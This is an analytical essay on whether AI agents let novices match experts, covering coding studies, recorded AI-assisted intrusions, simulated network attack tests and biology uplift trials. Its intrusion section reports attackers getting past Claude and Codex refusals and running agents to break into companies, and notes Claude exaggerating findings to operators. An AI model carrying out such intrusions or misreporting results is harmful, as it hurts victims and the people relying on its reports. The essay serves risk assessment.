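*From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 people who build software by vibe coding, divided into non-coders, novices and professional developers. All three groups described the quality of their code in broadly similar terms. Their code may in fact be similar, or the non-coders may not see what is wrong with theirs. A survey can't show which, and METR's first trial showed that even experienced programmers can be badly mistaken about how much AI is helping them. The survey paper concludes that vibe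 coding lets more people make software without making them equally able to evaluate it.

Experienced developers behave as if they shared that concern. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 developers and surveyed 99, all with at least three years' professional experience. The developers planned the work, supervised the agents closely and gave them only a few tasks at a time. They liked using agents for simple, repetitive jobs and kept them away from complex tasks and the core logic of a business. One respondent called agents "amazing as long as you are the driver". The agents of 2025 were much weaker than today's, so these habits may have loosened since. But in late 2026, Liao and colleagues still found that the scientists using ChatGPT supervised harder work more closely. The scientists followed up on about a third of the AI's answers, and more often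 when the request needed more expertise. A novice lacks the knowledge to tell which answers to question.

There is also evidence on the other side. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports the first controlled study of developers working with coding agents. The participants regularly used copilots, assistants that suggest code or answer questions about it. Agents reduced their effort and completed some tasks the participants might not have managed otherwise, but it was harder for participants to make sure they understood what the agents were doing. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) cites earlier studies of AI tools in which less experienced developers gained the most, while experienced ones found the suggestions disruptive and frustrating.

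*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a complete success. A non-programmer built an app in Romanian for managing school trips, which she and her colleagues needed at work. The tool made significant mistakes, but she wrote a specification, tested the app and got the bugs corrected without expert help. She had prepared by taking an online AI course and making more than twenty smaller projects. She was also well placed to know what the app should do and to notice when it did something else, so of the five abilities, she lacked little besides programming.

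None of these studies gave novices and experts the same agent and the same job, then had specialists grade the results. That would be the most direct way to measure what expertise still adds.

### Do agents replace expertise or reward it?

The evidence can be read as showing that agents replace expertise and that the remaining gaps will close. In Anthropic's records, the gap between programmers and non-programmers is already only five points. Models mostly couldn't do a freelancer's project or design a good study, but they are getting better at both within months. Fable 5.2 produced a business plan from a short request, and Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, judged it as good as impressive work from a team of MBA students. A novice can also ask the agent what an expert would want to know, and have other agents check the work for faults.

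The other reading is that agents are more useful to people who already have expertise. The more work an agent does, the more there is to judge, and someone who can judge it gets more out of every hour. Mollick turned a dull website into a good one with a few complaints because he knew what to complain about. Someone with lower standards using the same agent would have stopped at the first version.

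A little arithmetic shows how both can be right. Suppose an agent gets a job right with probability *p*, and the director has it start again until a result looks acceptable. The director accepts all good work and a fraction *f* of bad work. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the accepted result is actually right is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table assumes that an expert accepts a tenth of bad work and a novice accepts 80% of it.

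| How often the agent is right | Expert's accepted result is right | Novice's accepted result is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 56% |
| 90% | 99% | 92% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

As the agent improves, the novice's success rate goes from 35 points below the expert's to less than one point below, which is what people see when they say that agents replace expertise. Over the same range, the novice's hidden failures go from about five times as common as the expert's to about eight times. Where a hidden failure would do serious damage, experts remain much safer to rely on, even with excellent agents.

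The value of *f* also depends on the job. A novice may judge whether a game is playable nearly as well as an expert, but hardly any novice can tell whether a medical database is secure. The 8% risk of a hidden fault, shown in the table's middle row, might be acceptable for an app that organises school trips, because someone will notice a missing name before the bus leaves, but the boiler company would find the fault in its accounts only after it had spent the money.

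## Computer intrusions: what recorded cases and tests show

If AI agents let non-experts carry out harmful projects at all, this should show up first in computer intrusions. Nearly all the work happens on computers, and intruders usually find out within minutes whether they got the files. Even a novice who couldn't assess a set of accounts or the security of a medical database can tell whether a break-in worked. An attacker loses little when an attempt fails, and the failure rarely rules out another attempt. Attackers who only want money, and don't mind whose, can also skip every target that resists.

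Investigators also know more about these attacks than about most crimes, because they have sometimes obtained the attackers' own instructions to their agents.

### A novice with stolen agents

The fullest record of a novice at work is in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, which the security research firm OALABS published in June 2026. A friend of the firm found an intruder using one of their servers to attack other companies, and copied the intruder's whole working folder before cleaning the server. The folder held complete installations of Claude Code and Codex, with logs of more than 1,000 sessions. The logs and other files documented break-ins at 14 or more companies.

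The intruder did most of the work through Claude. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes vague instructions such as "recon this", a request for a general look at a target. Claude did the research, found the weak points, wrote the code, checked that it had got in and collected the data. After each success, it reported how it had gained access and what the stolen data might be worth. Of the five abilities in the accounting example, the intruder needed a crude version of the first, knowing what to ask for, and the agents supplied most of the rest.

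The models rarely refused. Over all those sessions, Claude blocked him nine times and Codex once, and he got past most of the blocks. Companies pay security testers to do much of the same work, so it is hard for a model to distinguish a criminal intrusion from an authorized test. OALABS also ran into several blocks, even though it was using Claude to build a tool for sorting his logs. The models in the logs, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, were at least a generation behind the best ones when the report came out. Better models would presumably have done more of the work for him, unless they had also refused more often.

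He probably paid little or nothing for the agents. The Claude installation belonged to a software developer who had been using it to design websites. On February 2, 2026, someone broke into the developer's server, and two weeks later its entire contents were sent to a server the attacker controlled. The working folder contained other stolen copies of Claude, so he seems to have taken over strangers' agents regularly.

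He was much worse at hiding. He ran his agents on somebody else's server, which left the logs where its owner could find them. In one session he asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which gave his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. In another, he confirmed his home internet address while investigating a possible break-in on one of his own machines. OALABS believes he is a young man in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. The agents had reduced the time and skill he needed for the break-ins, but his risk of discovery was still high.

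There is also no evidence that he made any money. Claude wrote a report titled "Goldmine" that ranked the companies by how much their data might bring in, and the agents eventually listed ways to profit from the data. Most of the blocks came at this stage. The logs don't confirm any sale or payment. He could have sold data somewhere the agents couldn't see, but that would have required a buyer who trusted him and a way to receive money anonymously, neither of which a coding agent provides.

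Nobody knows how far he would have got without agents. Amateurs were breaking into companies with ready-made programs long before language models existed, and he might have breached some of the 14 that way. Measuring how much the agents helped would require comparing him with a similar novice who had only the older tools.

### Who else has used agents to break in

Amazon's security researchers found another apparent novice in early 2026. *Attacker Breached 600 FortiGate Appliances in AI-Assisted Campaign* (Security Boulevard, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking attacker used several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which guard the entrances to organisations' networks. The devices were in over 55 countries, and the campaign took less than six weeks. According to The Hacker News (2026), Amazon thinks the attacker was one person or a small group seeking money,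 and that a campaign of this size would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team.

The campaign reached many targets but didn't get far into their networks. Carrier Management (2026) reports that once inside a network, the attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest routes, and moved on to other targets when security was better. Cybersecurity Dive adds that the attacker struggled to write new code or to work out why an attempt had failed. The AI services didn't make up for the attacker's lack of the fifth ability, recovering from failure. Some of these services may not have been working as agents. One planned attacks and wrote code, while another helped the attacker move around inside networks.

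Professionals had started using AI agents for intrusions earlier. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month and demand ransoms. Anthropic called this person sophisticated, so the case is evidence that one professional can do a team's work, but weaker evidence that a novice can do professional work.

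That November, Anthropic described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. By the company's estimate, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for only a handful of important decisions. A few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes exaggerated what it had found or produced login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. MSSP Alert quotes Anthropic's warning that less experienced groups could now potentially attempt attacks on this scale.

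In the second half of 2026, attackers began to use free software that runs a group of agents. The two best-known programs, Artex and Cairn, are for security testing, in which someone attacks a system with the owner's permission. A person names a target and an objective, and the agents plan the attack, share what they find and change course when something fails (Sabin, 2026, *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*). Artex appeared in July, and criminals were using it by August.

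The clearest example of what one person can now do is an attack that began on September 25. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a hacker sent agents to attack more than 1,200 websites and had nothing more to do after launching them. Over the next few weeks, the agents broke into about 100 companies (more than 100, according to Deccan Chronicle's 2026 article *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars*), including the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. The attack used about $5,000 worth of AI models. Nobody has published the hacker's identity or level of skill.

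In mid-November, several large organisations described similar attacks within days of each other. *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers a campaign in August and September. According to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026), human operators ran 25 separate operations, and the researchers could not match all of them to a target. Zorz's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that the operators spoke Chinese and got access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations. Their choice of targets suggests spying, but their skill is unknown.

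CrowdStrike, another security company, saw one group use Artex against more than 200 organisations over 11 days in October. It named the group Vapor Panda, and it uses "Panda" for groups it links to China, so these were probably professionals. Google reported that operators of unknown skill used Cairn to attack the US aerospace sector. *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to 'inflection point,' Google warns* (Geller, 2026) quotes Google as saying that hackers' use of AI had reached "a critical inflection point". Hackers were moving from typing requests by hand to letting groups of agents carry out several stages of an attack.

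Moses (2026), Amazon's security chief, reports that from October 3 to November 5, the company's decoy computers received requests from attacking agents that included the agents' working memory. This gave Amazon an unusually direct view of the attacks. The attackers, whose skill is again unknown, were stealing login details for AI models and using them to power more attacks. Their victims therefore paid for the agents, as did those of the novice in Addis Ababa.

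The official claim closest to the question of novices is in the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). The FBI says Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack many complicated targets at once, and that some attackers went from choosing a target to having privileged access (control of an account that can change the system) in under three hours. The FBI describes what the software makes possible but did not identify the operators, so a professional could have been behind every attack in the alert.

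| Case | Operator | Agents' share of the work | Targets | Duration | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | Professional | Much of the technical work | At least 17 organisations | About a month | Not reported | Stolen data, ransom demands |
| Spying campaign, September 2025 | Professional, state-linked | 80–90% | About 30 organisations | Not reported | Not reported | A small number of break-ins |
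| FortiGate devices, early 2026 | Novice | Unclear, some of it perhaps through chat | Devices in over 55 countries | January 11 to February 18 | Not reported | Over 600 devices, little success beyond them |
| Stolen agents, from February 2026 | Novice | Nearly all the technical work | Unknown | Unknown | Probably little, as the agents were stolen | At least 14 companies, no evidence of profit |
| Chipmakers, defence and civil society, August–September 2026 | Unknown | Large, but people ran the operations | At least 19 organisations | Up to two months | Not reported | Access or data at 10 |
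| October 2026 campaign | Unknown | Everything after the launch | Over 1,200 websites | A few weeks from September 25 | About $5,000 | About 100 companies |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | Probably professional | Not reported | Over 200 organisations | 11 days | Not reported | Not reported |
| Aerospace, reported November 2026 | Unknown | Several stages | US aerospace sector | Not reported | Not reported | At least one intrusion |
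| Theft of AI access, October–November 2026 | Unknown | Not reported | Not reported | At least a month | Partly paid by victims | More attacks with the stolen access |
| South Korean finance, 2026 | Unknown | Not reported | Several institutions | Not reported | Not reported | Data on about 67,000 people |

Only two of the ten cases involve apparent novices, and one of those novices mostly failed when a target put up any resistance. Three involve likely professionals, and nobody has reported the attackers' skill level in the other five. The cases are therefore much stronger evidence that agents make attackers faster than that they create new attackers. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) adds some support for the second claim. Cisco researchers studied prompts and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally exposed online, and found people of all skill levels developing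 attacks with AI.

### What a $50 break-in buys

The October campaign is the only one in the table with both a price and a count of failures. The agents got into about one site in twelve at roughly $4 a try, so each success cost about $50, the same as 25 minutes of work by the $120-an-hour engineer in the earlier comparison. An 8% success rate is good enough here because the agent can check for itself whether it got in.

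A failure rate of eleven in twelve hardly matters to a thief who will take data from any weak company, but it matters a great deal to someone who needs a particular victim. If a named company is about as hard to break into as the average site on the hacker's list, the chance of success is one in twelve, and trying again helps only if the first attempt failed because of bad luck rather than good security. A plan that required breaking into five such companies at the same time would work about once in 250,000 tries, assuming the outcomes were independent.

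A group that picks its targets carefully may do much better, as the operators in the Unit 42 case seem to have done. But "access or data" is a loose standard, and these operators may have targeted some organisations several times, so comparing the two success rates doesn't show how much skill adds.

John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that autonomous attacks produce a lot of suspicious activity, which may make them easier to detect. This is often acceptable to thieves, who only need to get the data out before anyone reacts. ITPro describes a mass attack that criminals finished in six hours. Agents are less useful to spies and saboteurs, who often have to stay inside a network unnoticed for weeks. But Hultquist worries that a state-backed group might not need weeks, and could disrupt a critical system before its defenders could step in.

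So far, agents have reduced the cost of opportunistic theft far more than the cost of attacking a chosen target. They have also made such theft less dependent on people's working hours. In October, an agent attacked the coding platform OpenCode for 48 hours without a break. Forlini reports that the attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users and spent those users' money, as much as $1,700 in some cases.

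### Tests on simulated networks

Tests, unlike criminal cases, let researchers see every attempt and where it stopped. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first examining it to taking full control. The institute estimates that an expert would need about 14 to 20 hours to complete them.

In March 2026, the institute published results for seven models released over 18 months. With the same text budget for each model, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The best single run reached step 22. Increasing an agent's text budget tenfold improved its results by up to 59%. Because this kind of improvement takes only money, a novice can get it as easily as an expert can.

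A month later, the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. If every step were equally hard and failures were independent, this success rate would imply about 96% reliability per step. At 90% per step, an agent would finish about once in 29 attempts. As with time horizons, a fairly small gain in reliability makes a long attack far more likely to succeed.

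The simulated network had no active defenders, and the agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. The results show that a model can carry out a long intrusion step by step, but not that it would succeed against a network with active defenders. Experts also set up and ran the tests. A novice with the same model might have stopped it too early, given it an unclear goal or failed to notice that it was stuck.

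The institute's second simulation is more relevant to large-scale harm because it represents the kind of industrial control equipment that runs power stations and waterworks. It has seven steps. In the March results, the newest models completed fewer than two on average, and Mythos Preview did not finish the simulation in April. Several stronger models have appeared since, so these results are a poor guide to what agents can do today. They do suggest that control equipment was harder for agents than office networks, at least at the time.

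Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) examines whether Mythos was as large an advance as its restricted release implied. From the public evidence, Epoch concluded that Mythos was a real jump in turning software flaws into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

A seven-month lead is significant but temporary. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so if the earlier trend continued, other models would have reached the same level by about November. Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks told Sabin that month that open-weight models were getting close to frontier capabilities. None of the ten cases in the table depended on Mythos. The novice who broke into 14 companies used models from 2025, and he presumably could have chosen harder targets.

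### Who reports intrusions, and which ones

Most of what the public knows about these attacks comes from companies with a commercial interest in them. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against hackers, and Amazon and Google sell security along with their cloud services. When Anthropic reports an attack, it advertises its model's capability and its own monitoring for misuse. These interests don't make the incidents false, and the FBI, which has no commercial interest, describes the same software. They are a reason to be careful with phrases like "inflection point", and even more careful with counts of organisations "targeted", since an attacker can target 200 organisations and get into none. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some security experts think established controls can contain most of the threat.

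What an official figure counts can change between versions. In its alert of November 13, the FBI said that an attack on customers of an online backup service had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 of their accounts. In a copy of the alert that Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) printed six days later, the attack had led to "attempted sign-ins" to those accounts. The second wording would be true even if the attackers got into none of them.

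Counts of attackers are also uncertain. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control pages open to the internet. A later search found 8,427, nine tenths of which first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the program, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). An unknown number of those pages belong to researchers and professional testers.

The public record is also a biased sample of cases. If a thousand novices used agents to attack companies and 999 gave up, the record would contain one success and no failures. That makes agents look more useful to novices than they are. But investigators recovered the logs in the OALABS case only because the operator was careless, and any careful novices might never appear in the record. These biases have opposite effects, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

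A large number of victims also doesn't mean that agents were involved. In November 2026, an unknown group infected about 178 major websites, including those of the BBC and Ikea, in less than a day through a single service they all used. Sabin found no sign of AI in the attack, which had more victims than the October campaign and took a small fraction of the time. The same month, services from Microsoft, Apple, several banks and the US aviation regulator all failed within about a week. According to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, officials blamed technical faults for most of the disruption, though the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident.

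None of the ten cases in the table came close to causing large-scale harm. The victims lost data, money and time, and some may suffer for years from what the thieves took. But nobody has reported that any of these attacks killed people or shut down a service that a society depends on. Many thefts don't add up to that kind of failure, because a thief who breaks into 100 companies chosen for their weak security learns little about how to shut down a particular hospital or power station, or how to keep it down once its staff start repairs.

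The targets have become more serious, however. On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of campaigns since at least October against several kinds of critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them on operators of critical infrastructure. US officials also believe that China-affiliated hackers using AI, who would be professionals, were behind recent break-ins at the CIA and the FBI, according to PYMNTS's *US Officials Link Recent CIA and FBI Hacks to Chinese Operatives* (2026).

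The FBI did not name any victims in its warning or say how many incidents there were. An attack on an electricity company could mean that someone copied files from an office computer or reached the equipment that controls the supply, and the public cannot tell which the agencies have been seeing.

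## Projects that need hands, materials and places

Projects that make or change something physical usually need premises, materials and manual skill, which breaking into a computer network does not. Agents have done much less to reduce this part of a project's cost.

Suppose that, once the booking service is running, the clinic manager wants the clinics to do their own blood tests. An agent can compare testing machines, draft the licence application, write instructions for staff and build the software that sends results to doctors. Somebody still has to pay for the machine, find a room for it, keep its chemicals cold and draw the blood. If these make up most of the cost, then by the bottleneck formula the project would be almost as expensive as before, even if the agent were free.

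### Why agents save less on physical work

A nurse can explain in two minutes how to find a vein, but the listener will probably still miss it. Finding one takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and which written instructions don't fully convey. An article from the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, uses two Greek words to describe what militants have to learn. *Techne* is a set of clear steps that a manual can teach and that work the same way anywhere, while *métis* is practical knowledge that people gain gradually by doing the thing itself. A language model can supply any amount of techne, but people still have to practice to gain métis.

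Practical skill can still spread quickly. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with 260 in the first half of 2023 alone, according to Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. They add that human skill, rather than AI knowledge, has spread between conflict zones so far. They expect AI to help with planning attacks, but think major barriers to carrying them out remain.

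Materials and equipment also limit how much a director gains from running many agents. A thousand agents can try a thousand versions of a program at once because copying the files costs almost nothing, but making that many versions of a physical product requires a thousand sets of materials and somewhere to put them. The director also depends on suppliers, who can refuse to ship what an agent orders.

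Physical projects can also involve long waits. The ten-stage project in the section on errors took about twenty tries when someone could check every stage. At five minutes a try, that takes under two hours. If each try requires a week for something to grow, dry or cure, the same project takes about five months, and a faster agent barely shortens it. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, draws the same contrast between mathematics, where a computer can often check a candidate solution immediately and at almost no cost, and biomedicine, where each test is "slow, costly, and partially informative".

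For a novice, "partially informative" may be the worst of the three. When a program crashes, the error message usually shows where. But if the clinics' new machine reads too high on a sample of known value, the cause could be old chemicals, a warm refrigerator, a machine out of adjustment, a dirty tube, rough handling or a delay before the test. If exactly one of the six is at fault and each takes a day to correct and retest, the staff will find it in three or four days on average. If two are at fault together and fixing either one alone doesn't help, an experienced technician would probably start with the right two, but the staff may have to work through 15 possible pairs, which takes about eight days on average.

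Agents are not yet good at this kind of judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five agents on 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. Each agent saw what the laboratory knew at the time and chose the next step, which the researchers compared with the laboratory's actual decision. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge but weren't applying it. An experienced biologist could supply such a hint, but a novice wouldn't know that one was needed.

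Raw laboratory data are also messier than the data in most AI benchmarks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in November 2026, partly because existing benchmarks use images selected for scientific papers. Everyday work produces failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

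### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-documented case of a wealthy group failing at physical work is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, two dozen properties, and offices in three other countries. That year it released poison gas on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 12 people. It had also spent years working on biological weapons, which are not known to have harmed anyone.

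Investigators at first paid little attention to Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme because the chemical one had caused the casualties. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) filled much of the gap in *Aum Shinrikyo* by interviewing key members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who had worked on the early stages of the research, reviewed the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

The cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on its weapons programmes. The head of the biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. But the programme's head had little practical experience of working with bacteria. Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab."

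Danzig and colleagues estimate that the cult made about 450 tonnes of liquid for its first round of attacks in 1990. The liquid had shown no effect in tests on mice, and a member who fell into a tank of it was unharmed, but the cult still sprayed it around Tokyo. A second effort in 1993 also seems to have hurt no one. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation in both cases is that the cult never had harmful material.

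The table below shows Aum's position on each of the six parts of a project's cost. The last column is a judgement about what today's agents could have done.

| Part of the cost | Aum's position | What an agent might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Work hours | Plenty of followers, many unaware of what they were making | Little |
| Skill | Scientific training, but little practice with bacteria | Better advice, but no practice |
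| Coordination | About a dozen insiders who carried out the crimes themselves | Faster planning, and perhaps fewer insiders |
| Materials and access | Money and buildings, but probably never the right material | Little, because other people controlled it |
| Failed attempts | Repeated failures that the leaders tolerated | Earlier warnings, if the leaders had listened |
| Risk of discovery | One shutdown after arrests, and later a missed chance for the police | Fewer questions to outsiders, but more written records |

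An agent would probably have helped the cult most by giving advice. A secret programme can't easily consult specialists, but the cult could have consulted a willing agent in private. The agent might well have pointed out that a product with no effect on mice was not worth spraying, but the members already had that result and went ahead. Bleek describes short attention spans, little patience for technical problems and a programme that restarted largely on the leader's whim. Because the cult would also have been directing the agent, these failures of direction would probably have affected its work too.

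The police came closer to stopping the cult than its own failures did. In 1990, after officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. In 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings. The police visited and took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

Analysts disagree about how reassuring this is. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argued that if a group with Aum's resources and motivation could fail, mass-casualty bioterrorism must be harder than many people assume. Bleek largely agrees and adds that solving any one of Aum's problems would have left it facing others. If a project has four independent obstacles and a group has a one-in-five chance of getting past each, its chance of success is one in 625. An agent that removed one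 obstacle would raise that chance to one in 125, which is five times higher but still low. An agent that removed three would raise it to one in five.

Bleek also thinks Aum's bungling mattered as much as the inherent difficulty, so a more careful group might get further. The case is weaker evidence about chemical weapons. Danzig says someone with the right training can follow a recipe in chemistry in a way that doesn't work with living things. Aum did kill people with chemical weapons, although several of its attempts to assassinate individuals with them failed. The more a job resembles following a recipe, the more a language model could plausibly contribute.

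### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on whether AI gives novices laboratory skills. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer, or were brief.

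The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Everyone could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but involved a harmless virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and they could try as often as they liked. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

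The AI group had chatbots rather than agents.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so. With such small numbers, the difference is not meaningful. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend that falls short of significance.

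Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. These results make a large average effect unlikely, but they are consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

The trial had less statistical power than planned because the work was harder than people expected. The researchers designed it assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with excellent forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. Their forecasts averaged 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

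The trial also left out much of what a real project would cost. Participants didn't have to find a laboratory, buy materials or hide their work, and they did the tasks separately rather than as parts of one project. In those respects it was easier than doing the same work alone and in secret. But 156 hours is a short time to learn a trade, and a determined person could spend years on it.

### Was tacit knowledge really the barrier?

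The obvious explanation for the result is that the models could supply the biological knowledge but the novices lacked the manual skill, and there is some evidence for this. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to hold the equipment. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

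But more than half the novices managed to grow cells without AI, even though that was supposed to be the task that needed practised hands. Novices did much worse at assembling DNA, which depends partly on decisions a person could make at a desk, such as which pieces to join. The models often got those decisions wrong. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

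In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND re-examined the participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models often gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Models from 2026 answered more accurately.

This makes the trial, though well designed, a weaker guide to the present. Today's better models should help if bad advice was holding the novices back. But if they also lacked manual skill, correct advice will get more people past the design stage and leave them stuck at the next one. The transcripts can't show whether manual skill was also a problem, because nobody knows what those novices would have done with correct advice.

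### Better plans without better results

The benefit of AI is much larger for work done at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. The problems involved no lab work, and some allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. The novices with AI had several chatbots and a research tool, a small agent that searches the web and writes reports.

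In its 2025 evaluations of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, Anthropic tested something closer to a whole project. Novices worked with a model over an extended period on how someone might acquire a biological weapon, and Anthropic compared them with people who had no model. Zhang and colleagues report that these trials showed notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Such trials have often had only eight to ten participants, and they measure what people can work out or write down without a laboratory.

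A fourfold improvement in planning and no clear improvement at the bench can both be right. Suppose a novice succeeds only with an adequate plan and adequate execution. If bad plans stop most people, making good plans four times as common makes success four times as common. But if 80% of internet users eventually find an adequate plan, AI can raise that only to 100%. With a 7% chance of executing it properly, success goes from 5.6% to 7%. A trial would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of noticing. (The figures are illustrative, but they show how little a desk test can reveal about the bench.)

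A model's score when working alone is even less direct evidence of what a novice can do with it. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But experts wrote those questions, so they had already identified the relevant details and described them in the right terms. A novice with a cloudy dish may leave out the detail that would identify the problem. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models alone often outperformed the novices using them.

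Agents could reduce that loss, because the person doesn't have to ask them as many questions. They can also run design software and check their own work, which would have helped with the task that most of the novices in Cambridge failed. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested eight models as agents on practical molecular biology, including writing instructions for laboratory machines, and compared them with 175 hours of work by human experts. The agents matched or exceeded the experts, and the researchers tried one of the tasks in a real laboratory. No novices took part, however, and a person using the same agent at an ordinary bench would still have to do the physical work.

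No published trial appears to have given novices both a laboratory and 2026 agents, so we can't tell from the 2025 chatbot result what agents add. Experts in neighbouring fields may gain more from agents than novices do. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that these experts could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Someone with years of laboratory experience already has the practical skills, and an agent can supply much of the specialist knowledge they lack.

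### Other people's hands, and robots

A person without laboratory skills can pay someone who has them. In a small example from the Cambridge trial, participants who had assembled a piece of DNA could have a company sequence it within a day, so nobody had to learn that step. If novices could buy most steps this way, or have machines do them, tacit knowledge would matter much less. An agent could do the designing and ordering, and the person might not have to do any laboratory work.

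Agents can already run some laboratory equipment. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes an agent that lets scientists run an automated laboratory with requests in plain language instead of code. It can write a procedure, submit it to the machines and operate individual devices. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes agents that worked in a physics laboratory as principal investigator, computational researcher, experimentalist and manager. But people had assembled the apparatus, told the agents what it could do, and set limits on voltage and power.

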